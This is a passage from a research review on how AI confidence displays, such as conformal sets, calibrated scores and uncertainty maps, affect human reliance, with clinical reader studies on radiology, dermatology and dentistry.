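3. For a new photograph, include every diagnosis with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%.

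If the AI gives a new photograph an 85% probability of showing a mole, 10% for melanoma and 5% for a wart, the set contains only "mole". If the probabilities are instead 45%, 35% and 20%, the set contains "mole" and "melanoma".

The method works because the new photograph's true diagnosis also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the old ones, this score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among all ten scores. In eight of those positions, it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct diagnosis.

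The guarantee is that a set will contain the correct answer with at least 80% probability, averaged over the random choice of the old cases and the new one. It requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. It holds even if the AI is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though the sets are then longer.

The 80% guarantee applies to all cases taken together, not to each patient, diagnosis or size of set. If the sets contained the correct diagnosis for 77 of 80 easy photographs but only three of 20 hard ones, they would still reach 80% overall. The guarantee may fail if the clinic buys a different camera or starts to see different kinds of patients. It covers only whether the set contains the correct diagnosis, so the person may still choose a wrong one from it.

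### Experiments with answer sets

Cresswell and colleagues tested conformal sets on 450 people, with 50 in each of nine groups. The tasks were naming objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in online comments and classifying names in sentences. For each task, one group had no help, one always saw the AI's three most likely answers, and one saw conformal sets. Both kinds of list contained the correct answer about equally often, and participants knew how often. They practised on 20 examples and saw the correct answer after every decision.

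People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with three-answer lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three-answer lists. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, and their length showed how uncertain the AI was. Conformal sets helped most when they contained only one answer. They did not consistently save time.

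However, the AI's top answer was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task, so people would have done better to copy it. The same was true of the task with names, but not of the one with photographs. Cresswell and colleagues did not compare the sets to a single answer with a confidence score, the alternative many designers would consider first.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared image labeling by 600 people who had either no help, the AI's top answer and its score, its top ten answers and their scores, or a conformal set. They chose from 1,000 possible labels. Each person saw four ordinary images and 12 that the researchers had distorted with effects such as blur, snow or frost.

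On ordinary images, accuracy was lower with the sets than with the lists of top answers. A likely reason is that many of the sets were very long. The sets for one group of hard ordinary images averaged 51.5 labels.

The sets did better than the other displays on distorted images. The conformal set contained the correct label for 18 of the 20 hardest distorted images, compared with eight for the top-ten list. The formal guarantee did not cover these images, because the researchers had set the threshold using undistorted ones. The sets grew longer as the AI became less certain, which happened to keep the correct label in most of them. They might miss the correct label more often under other kinds of change.

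Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) also found long sets to be a problem in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*. Sets helped people in general, but conformal sets could be too large to be useful, so the researchers proposed leaving some cases entirely to the human expert. Their groups had only 15 people each, which Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues consider too few to detect differences in accuracy.

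A designer could also restrict people to answers in the set. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues cite an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which this restriction tended to make people more accurate when the AI was well calibrated. But *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites an analysis of how the restriction can make decisions worse. If the set omits the right diagnosis, a doctor who would have found it herself can no longer choose it.

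### Which differences have been replicated

Most replicated results concern the effect of showing uncertainty at all. In both of Holstein and colleagues' experiments, people relied less on wider ranges. Both of Zhao and colleagues' groups adopted low-uncertainty predictions more often when they could see the uncertainty.

Several evaluations found that people read probabilities more accurately from quantile dot plots than from intervals, and this is the best-supported result among the format comparisons. It is much less clear that dot plots improve decisions about when to rely on an AI.

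Conformal sets did better than fixed three-answer lists in three tasks with different participants, but all three tasks were in one study, and the lists did not show uncertainty. Compared with lists that included confidence scores, the sets did worse on ordinary images and better on distorted ones. A hospital therefore could not assume that conformal sets would help its doctors more than confidence scores would.

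The evidence for the other differences between formats is even weaker. The advantage of frequencies over percentages comes from one small experiment that used an unusual frequency statement, and the advantage of question marks over violin plots differed between two groups in the same study.

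## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong

No display format can correct a wrong confidence score. A reviewer who believes scores that are too high will skip checks that are worth making. How often this happens depends on where the score comes from, and how much harm it does depends partly on whether reviewers notice the error.

### How a language model's confidence is produced

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and developers can turn these probabilities into a confidence score. For a multiple-choice question, they take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 100%. For other short answers, they can give the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of those two words. If "true" has a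 probability of 60% and "false" has 20%, the score is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. The version in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also counts variants of the two words, such as those in capitals.

A token's probability measures how well it fits the text before it, not whether the resulting statement is true. If a model has just written several sentences of mistaken reasoning in favour of a six-hour fast, "six" may be almost certain to come next. A correct statement can also have a low probability because there are many ways to word it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often withhold token probabilities for their commercial models.

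A second method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model and takes little computation, but the answer is generated text, so it may depend on how the request was worded. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B gave its highest level of confidence on 97.7% of questions but was right on only 57.2%. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing, with a discrimination score of 0.55. A score based on its token probabilities reached 0.70, so those probabilities contained information about its errors that the stated confidence did not.

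Developers can combine the two methods by looking at the probabilities behind the stated number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a system that makes the model begin its confidence with "0." and then reads the probability of each possible next digit. If 9 has a probability of 60% and 7 has 40%, the system averages the midpoints of their ranges, 0.95 and 0.75, weighted by those probabilities, to get 0.87. A reader who saw only the most likely digit, 9, would think the model was more confident than that.

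The third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the answers can differ. Suppose a developer asks a model ten times how long a cataract patient should fast, and it answers "six hours" seven times, "two hours" twice and "four hours" once. The system reports "six hours" with 70% confidence, although the hospital's rule is two hours. Ten answers also give only a rough estimate. If the model's long-run rate of answering "six hours" is 70%, another ten answers could easily give 50% or 90%. Fifty answers would usually come within about 13 percentage points of 70%, but would need five times as much computing. For a long draft, the system would also have to decide which differently worded answers meant the same thing.

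Agreement among a model's answers measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results from 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who had drawn 50 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice test with four options per question, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

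The large model's agreement still gave some indication of accuracy. By Ding's figures, its most common answer was right about 52% of the time when agreement was at least 80%, and about 35% of the time when it was lower. But on the same questions, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini had a wider gap, from 64% to about 32%. The larger model was more consistent without being more accurate, so its agreement indicated less about its errors. Ding suggests training that makes a model concentrate on one answer may be responsible, but did not test this.

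Asking a different company's model may not solve the problem. In an exploratory check, Ding found similar overconfidence in Anthropic's Claude models, and the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. Ding also compared agreement, stated confidence and the true-or-false method on 50 questions, but the differences were too uncertain to show that any of the three was best.

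### How good current scores are

Most recent tests find that models' scores contain some information about which answers are wrong, but that the numbers themselves can be far off.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome, for which lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of Google's most recent models in the test.

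Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's Brier score of 0.103 reflects both its accuracy and its generally higher confidence on right answers. It was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% confidence on every question would have given it a worse score of 0.143. However, a quarter of the questions asked for facts that the models had no way to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model can do well on this test by giving such questions low confidence, but that would not help a surgeon choose between two ordinary-looking drafts about eye drops.

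A model can be extremely overconfident about problems at the limit of its ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled 10.3% of the problems. Choosing problems by the model's own estimates favours those it overrates, so the gap might be smaller on problems someone else picked. The estimates still had a discrimination of 0.71, close to that of the imaginary clinic's two-level display, so they could help a mathematician decide which attempted proofs to read first.

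Open medical models show why buyers should ask about discrimination separately. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested open language models on the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training, and found a discrimination of about 0.80. Extra medical training reduced accuracy and lowered confidence on every answer. This appeared to improve the confidence scores, but they got no better at picking out wrong answers, and a hospital could have got the same benefit by subtracting a few points from every score.

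Training aimed directly at confidence works better, though less well on unfamiliar questions. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, such training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on questions like those used in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on other questions. These figures are for confidence averaged over the most common of several sampled answers. But *Position* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can make calibration worse. A developer who updates a model therefore can't assume that its confidence scores still mean the same thing.

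### Confident errors in radiology

RadLE 2.0, short for Radiology's Last Exam, tests whether models leave a diagnosis to a doctor when they should. Its makers, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, ran 16 models on 200 cases in 2026. For each case, a model could give a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence diagnosis earned full points if it was right and lost the same number if it was wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero.

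The maximum was 2,000 points, or ten per case. A model that answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 120 right would score 400. A model that answered only 100, got 80 right and left the other 100 to a radiologist would score 600, despite 40 fewer correct diagnoses.

Radiologists scored 988.7, and the highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, nearly matching the radiologists, but it scored lower than Claude Fable 5, so it must have lost many points by being confident about wrong diagnoses or unsure of right ones. Several leading commercial models made many misdiagnoses with high confidence. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. The lab calculated that several models would have scored much better if they had answered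 "I don't know" more often.

Even this scoring rule is lenient by clinical standards. If a right answer gains *a* points and a wrong one loses *b*, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*). On the Spanish exam that threshold is 25%, so models that were right on a third of their least confident answers had no reason to leave any blank. For answers given at full confidence in RadLE 2.0, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong diagnosis did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, the threshold would be 90%, and confident errors would lower the models' scores much more.

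The results are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in everyday work. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version as 50 cases of a kind that radiologists routinely struggle with. Trainees got 45% of them right and experts 83%. The best model's accuracy rose from 30% to 51% within about two months, so accuracy figures for particular models quickly become outdated. The lab has announced a full paper on version 2.0, with a classification of the errors. RadLE 2.0 also tested models without doctors reading their answers, so it doesn't show how a doctor would respond to a confident misdiagnosis.

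### Labels that contradict the answer

Two studies tested this with laypeople. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants gave an initial answer to each puzzle, saw the AI's advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and then gave a final answer. The researchers wrote the advice in advance and made it right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone solved about 26% of the puzzles.

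In eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the advice, showing high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. Accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers. It rose by only two points on the seven puzzles where the label was reversed. The other five puzzles had medium-confidence labels.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but calibration is usually a property of many scores taken together. If a calibrated AI gives 80% confidence to ten answers, two should be wrong, and by Fregosi and colleagues' definition those two would be miscalibrated. Their experiment is about discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, case by case. No real system could show only matching labels unless it could already identify its wrong answers, so a hospital could not expect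 to gain 20 points by calibrating its scores.

The experiment shows how strongly people follow a confidence label. When people were wrong at first and the AI was right, they ended up with the right answer more than half the time if the AI's confidence was high, but only rarely if it was low. When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, they were more likely to abandon their answer if the AI's confidence was high. Following the label was not a good strategy, because it matched whether the AI was right on only eight of the 15 puzzles with high or low labels, hardly better than a coin toss, and nobody told the participants this.

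Users also rated the advice as more useful when its confidence was high (2.48 out of 4) than when it was low (1.87). Ratings differed much less between labels that matched (2.21) and labels that didn't (2.09). A company that chose between models by user ratings could therefore choose the more overconfident one.

The size of the gap between 20 points and two points is uncertain. Matching and reversed labels appeared on different puzzles, everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, and there were only seven or eight of each kind. If the AI's help happened to be more useful on the first group of puzzles, that would have inflated the difference.

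### Scores that are too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead varied the overall level of the confidence scores. Participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, a task that people working alone got right about 65% of the time. Three groups of 42 people saw AI confidence that averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, while the AI's accuracy was 70% in every group. After ten practice photographs and some questions about the AI, participants judged 30 more photographs, answering once before they saw the AI's advice and again afterward.

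In the first experiment, participants got no feedback, and few noticed when the AI's confidence was wrong. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI called it overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI called it underconfident. Choosing at random among the three descriptions would have been right 33% of the time. Most thought the confidence was about right, which is not surprising, since without the correct answers they could compare the AI only with their own guesses.

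In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 other people at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave participants the correct answer after each practice photograph and the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. Even so, only about three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then described its calibration correctly.

The table shows averages per person for the final 30 photographs, calculated from Li and colleagues' figures. It treats every correction as a switch to the AI's right answer.

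| Average confidence shown | Told about calibration? | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (accurate) | No | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 60% (too low) | No | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 70% (accurate) | Yes | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Displaying a confidence score ten percentage points too high or too low removed about 40% of the benefit of the AI's advice. People gave up more of their own right answers when the score was too high and ignored more good advice when it was too low.

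Telling people about the AI's overconfidence halved the number of their own correct answers that they gave up, but they also accepted less good advice, so the net gain hardly changed. In signal detection terms, the warning seems mainly to have shifted their criterion for accepting advice. Telling people about the AI's underconfidence should have increased their reliance on it, but made no significant difference. Their trust in the accuracy of its predictions fell, although the AI was as accurate as before. Perhaps people took any fault in the confidence scores as a sign of a bad system.

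The wording of the warning may have contributed. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that showed 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time, a gap twice the real one. People who took the example literally would have become too suspicious. Everyone in the second experiment got both the warning and the feedback, so their effects can't be separated.

Correcting the scores before anyone sees them would be simpler than asking every reviewer to adjust them mentally. If a display is consistently ten points too high, a designer can subtract ten points from each score. This requires some cases with known answers, and it doesn't help when the scores fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

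Neither Li and colleagues nor Fregosi and colleagues included a group that saw the AI's advice without a confidence score. Their experiments therefore show that inaccurate scores are worse than accurate ones, but not whether they are worse than showing no score.

### Judging an answer from its text

A reviewer without a confidence score has to judge the AI's confidence from what it wrote. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, by Steyvers and colleagues, measured how well people do this. In the experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

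Discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities and 0.59 to 0.60 for people reading the models' ordinary explanations. When participants replaced a model's multiple-choice answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge, and specialists should do better on questions in their own field.

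Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) with short ones (24 to 34 words) and with bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People's discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was about the same with long explanations (0.54) as with bare statements (0.57). This is a reason to be wary of an AI that adds a paragraph of justification to each draft, unless the paragraph gives the reviewer something to check.

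People's confidence in the model's answers was lowest when an explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure" and highest with "I am sure". In the experiment, these phrases had no connection to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of phrases that reflected it, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the token probabilities. In these, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

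This was a simulation in which no participant saw a whole series of answers with matching phrases, so it may not predict how people would respond over weeks of work. The benefit would also depend on the underlying score. If a developer had linked the phrases to Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence, nearly every answer would have begun with "I am sure", including most of the wrong ones.

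## Clinical studies of diagnostic AI that shows its confidence

Clinicians should gain more from a confidence display than the laypeople in most of these experiments did, because they can often recognise what the AI missed. Researchers have tested this mainly in reader studies, in which clinicians judge stored scans or photographs away from the patient.

A reader study can show that a confidence display improves reliance only if it counts the AI errors that clinicians catch and compares the same AI output with and without the display, and few studies do both.

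### Certainty in words

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. All but one were dermatologists or training to be. Nearly all judged the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and in the third also saw an explanation that named suspicious or reassuring features and outlined them on the image. The text described the evidence for a feature as "strong" if the AI's calibrated probability was above 70%, and otherwise as "some" evidence.

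Seeing the AI's diagnosis raised the clinicians' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, from 66.2% to 72.3%. When they also saw the explanation and the certainty wording, accuracy was 73.2%, which was not a significant further gain. The AI alone was 81% accurate.

Chanda and colleagues also found that clinicians' agreement with the AI when it was wrong rose from 63.0% with the diagnosis alone to 67.9% with the additions, though the change could have been due to chance. If the AI was right on 81% of the images, their figures imply that agreement with its correct diagnoses rose from about 80% to 82%. Clinicians therefore seem to have agreed with the AI slightly more often without getting better at spotting its errors.

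The wording made no difference to how much clinicians trusted each diagnosis. On a ten-point scale, their trust averaged 6.95 when the AI was certain and 6.96 when it wasn't. Overall trust, however, was about 17.5% higher than in the second round. Clinicians were slightly more confident in their own diagnoses when the AI was certain (7.82 compared with 7.69), but about half of that gap existed before they could see the AI's certainty.

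The clinicians may have missed the signal that a diagnosis was uncertain. A diagnosis counted as uncertain if none of its features had strong evidence, so they had to notice that a word was missing. The explanation also appeared alongside the certainty, and a persuasive one could have offset the caution that low certainty should produce. Showing a percentage beside the diagnosis, with no explanation, would be a better test.

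In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students an AI's diagnostic recommendations with no, moderate or high levels of uncertainty information. Both moderate and high levels improved participants' understanding of the AI and the mental effort the task required. These two factors accounted statistically for effects on appropriate reliance.

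Jaki and colleagues conclude that moderate information works best, but high levels also improved both factors linked to reliance. High levels fell short only in making the AI seem more transparent. That is a weak reason to show clinicians less, because perceived transparency was not linked to reliance. The links are also less convincing than a count of errors caught would be, because participants who understood the AI better may have been better at diagnosis anyway.

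### Higher trust and faster reviews

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, tested a coloured map, laid over an MRI scan of the spine, that shows where an AI's outline of infected tissue is least certain. The outline helps surgeons plan how much tissue to remove. To estimate its uncertainty, the AI makes many predictions for each scan with random parts of its network switched off, then combines them.

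Nine physicians each reviewed 30 scans with the AI's outlines, 15 with the map and 15 without. The map raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the average review time from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Physicians also rated the outlines higher with the map (3.7 compared with 3.4), although the same AI had drawn all of them.

Duan and colleagues did not report whether physicians caught more wrong outlines, so these results are not evidence of calibrated reliance. The published trust scores average good and bad outlines together, so they don't show whether trust rose only where it should have. The researchers deliberately took a third of the scans from those with the poorest outlines, so the map should have made physicians more doubtful on many scans. The shorter reviews are equally hard to interpret, because physicians may have gone straight to the doubtful areas or looked less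 carefully at everything else.

The uncertainty map marked the faulty area in four of the five scans on which the AI had obviously failed, though this measures the map's accuracy, not the physicians'. On 50 scans from two other hospitals, flagging outlines whose average uncertainty exceeded a cut-off caught 84.3% of the unreliable ones but also 20.4% of the reliable ones. About one in ten unflagged outlines was unreliable.

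Duan and colleagues suggest that unflagged outlines could go straight to automated measurement and surgical planning, which is a form of deferral. By their figures, about six unreliable outlines per 100 scans would then go unreviewed. Whether that is worse than current practice depends on how many of those six a physician with the map would have caught. The experiment did not measure this, although it could have.

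### Changes for better and worse

In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) counted the errors four radiologists made when judging 200 breast lesions. Biopsies had already established whether each lesion was cancerous. The radiologists first saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then also its prediction and its certainty as a percentage. They could change their answers as they went.

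The radiologists' accuracy was 75.0% without help, 75.3% with the heatmap and 77.8% with all the aids. The AI alone was right about 73% of the time, so on average the radiologists with AI were more accurate than either alone. This result is rare, but it needs repeating because the study had four readers and a p-value of 0.045. On average, each radiologist changed about 21 answers, correcting about 14 mistakes and introducing about eight.

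All four radiologists said the AI's certainty affected whether they trusted its prediction. They said a certainty of 70–80%, together with a plausible heatmap, led them to revise an answer. But Jungmann and colleagues reported no separate result for the prediction without its certainty, so the prediction alone may have produced the whole gain.

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, tested an AI that marked suspicious areas on mammograms and rated the level of suspicion as none, low, medium or high. This rating is less informative than a confidence score in one respect, because "no findings" does not show the AI's confidence that there is nothing to find.

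Ten radiology residents rated 223 breasts on the standard BI-RADS scale, which here ran from 1 (normal) to 5 (very likely cancer). Four weeks later, they saw their ratings again alongside the AI's output and could revise them. They changed their classification in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings. Their confidence changed in 19.2%, rising in 372 readings and falling in 57.

Of the 216 changed classifications, 60.6% moved towards the rating that two expert radiologists had agreed on and 37.0% moved away from it. Exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. The improvement was larger for ratings of 4 or 5, which usually lead to a biopsy. When the experts gave such a rating, the residents did so 82.3% of the time after seeing the AI's output, up from 72.0%, and they raised no more false alarms than before. Cîrlig and colleagues did not compare the ratings with biopsy results, so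 the experts could be wrong.

In 325 readings, residents changed their confidence but not their rating, and in 83% of these they said they had trusted the AI over their first judgement. This did no harm unless the rating was wrong, in which case the resident was now surer of a mistake and presumably less likely to ask a colleague.

Cîrlig and colleagues did not include a second reading without AI, so some of the changes may have come from looking again. Jungmann and colleagues' radiologists judged all the lesions twice without help, six weeks apart, and their agreement with themselves implies that each changed the answer for roughly 20% to 35% of the lesions. Cîrlig and colleagues' residents could see their earlier ratings, which should have kept them more consistent, but it is unclear how much of the 9.7% was due to the AI.

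The direction of the changes suggests that the AI had some influence. When its suspicion was high, residents raised 63 ratings and lowered three, and when it found nothing, they raised 12 and lowered 67. Residents might have made some of these changes just by taking a careful second look, since the AI's high suspicion often pointed to real abnormalities.

Clinicians also change their diagnoses for better and for worse when the AI doesn't emphasize certainty. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (2025), inexperienced residents used AI to look for broken bones in children. They corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and abandoned a correct one in 1.5%. A good confidence display would reduce the abandoned correct diagnoses without reducing the corrections.

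### Reliability on similar past cases

A display can replace the confidence score with the AI's accuracy on similar past cases. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, Gurney, Behzad et al., 2026) recommends this for physicians. It draws on an experiment with 272 people in which stating the AI's accuracy on similar cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited American adults online, rather than clinicians, and asked them to guess whether people in census data earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made 40 guesses and learned after each one whether it was right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

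| Help | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |

Participants shown an ordinary confidence score therefore did at least as well as those shown the AI's accuracy on similar people. Both groups did significantly better than participants without AI, but the researchers had recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning it at random. Showing accuracy on similar people added 2.5 percentage points compared with showing the prediction alone, which could be due to chance with about 50 participants in each group.

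In Behzad and colleagues' study, the confidence score and the similar-case figure were both misleadingly high on four of the AI's eight errors. The odds that people followed these wrong predictions were about 1.9 times as high with the similar-case figure as with the prediction alone, and about 2.8 times as high with the confidence score. The difference between the two displays was not significant. These results do not support Wang and co-authors' statement that the similar-case figure was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

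On the other four errors, the similar-case figure and the confidence score were both low, and the odds that people followed the AI fell by about 45% with the similar-case figure and 39% with the confidence score. People followed the number whether or not it was a good guide, much as Fregosi and colleagues' participants followed confidence labels on logic puzzles.

Accuracy on similar cases may still be easier for a physician to interpret, since it describes what has happened rather than what a model calculates. But it requires deciding which cases count as similar. Behzad and colleagues used a second model that sorted people into groups by how often the AI had been right about them. This model was 66% accurate at telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. A hospital would need many past cases with confirmed diagnoses to do much better.

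### Novices and experts

Less experienced clinicians have more to gain from an AI that is more accurate than they are, but they are also less able to tell when it is wrong. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), a study in Singapore, AI help raised the share of cancers found by junior residents from 56.9% to 61.6% and by senior residents from 55.4% to 64.1%. The consultants' share rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, which was not a significant change.

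*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) shows the risk to novices more clearly. Twenty radiology residents decided how to manage 15 invented breast cases with the help of AI risk estimates, some of which conflicted with the case. Advanced residents chose correctly 90.7% of the time when the estimate fitted the case and 89.3% when it didn't. The overall figures imply that early-stage residents' accuracy fell from about 77% to 45%. This drop occurred even though residents as a whole had much less confidence in the conflicting estimates.

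This affects experts too. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026) had six dental students, six dentists and six dental radiologists look for early decay on 369 tooth surfaces in X-rays, first alone and then, at least four weeks later, with an AI that marked decay but didn't show how certain it was. The table compares their answers with those of an expert panel. The last column gives d′, calculated from the group averages, which measures how well the participants told decayed surfaces from sound ones.

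| Group | Decayed surfaces found, without → with AI | Sound surfaces cleared | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 59% → 60% | 95% → 97% | 1.9 → 2.1 |
| Dentists | 72% → 64% | 92% → 97% | 2.0 → 2.2 |
| Radiologists | 78% → 70% | 91% → 94% | 2.1 → 2.1 |
| AI alone | 55% | 99% | 2.5 |

The AI rarely marked a sound surface but missed almost half of the decayed ones, and students, dentists and radiologists all shifted towards this pattern. On average, each radiologist missed about 12 more decayed surfaces and wrongly marked about seven fewer sound ones. Their d′ hardly changed, so they had become more reluctant to report decay rather than worse at reading X-rays. Overall accuracy changed significantly only for students, who improved. All three groups became more confident, even in their wrong answers.

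Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues recommend that such tools display their confidence at every point of the image. This would be better than a score beside each marking, because a lesion that the AI missed has no marking and so would get no score. An uncertainty map like Duan and colleagues' covers the whole scan, so it can draw attention to a missed lesion.

It is unclear who benefits most from seeing uncertainty. In Duan and colleagues' experiment, the map raised residents' trust by 0.9 points and that of the most senior physicians by 0.4, but there were only three physicians at each level. Without a count of errors, the larger increase among residents could mean that the map was most useful to them or that it falsely reassured those least able to notice a bad outline. Chanda and colleagues instead found a weak tendency for more experienced clinicians to gain more accuracy from the explanations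 and certainty wording. Clinicians who rarely examined moles under magnification did best with the plain diagnosis and lost the most when the researchers added the explanations and certainty wording.

### What reader studies leave out

Clinicians usually know things about a patient that are not in the image. The residents in Cîrlig and colleagues' study and the radiologists in Jungmann and colleagues' study had no clinical information, so they lacked one of their main advantages over the AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested professional radiologists with and without clinical information. On average, this information improved their performance, but AI predictions did not.

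The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, a mistake called correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these errors, it is usually better to give each case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help. This is a reason to use confidence scores to decide whether the AI or a radiologist handles each case, instead of showing the scores to clinicians.

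Reader studies also tend to include far more disease and more AI errors than clinicians normally see. Half of the lesions in Chanda and colleagues' study were melanomas, and about half of those in Jungmann and colleagues' were cancers. In Duan and colleagues' test set, 71% of the flags on outlines were correct because more than a third of the outlines were unreliable. If only 5% were unreliable, fewer than one flag in five would be correct, and clinicians might start to ignore the flags (the cry-wolf effect).

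Some of the omissions could make a display look less useful than it is. In practice, a dermatologist who is unsure about a mole can have it removed and tested. Chanda and colleagues let clinicians choose between leaving a mole and removing it, but counted both answers as "not melanoma" when calculating accuracy. If low certainty led a clinician to remove a melanoma she thought was probably harmless, they counted her answer as an error, although the patient would have got the right treatment.

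Clinicians in these studies could respond to a low score only by looking at the same image again. In a clinic, they could examine the patient, order another scan or ask a colleague, if they had the time. The dental study set no time limit, though other researchers have tested pathologists under one. *From Confidence to Checking* (Farahmandazad and Yoo, 2026) proposes an experiment on how the design of a clinical AI's interface affects clinicians' accuracy and the way they monitor and regulate their own diagnoses. Recording which extra tests clinicians order after a low score, and how many errors those tests reveal, would show whether the display leads to useful checks.

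## Checking AI-written clinical notes and messages

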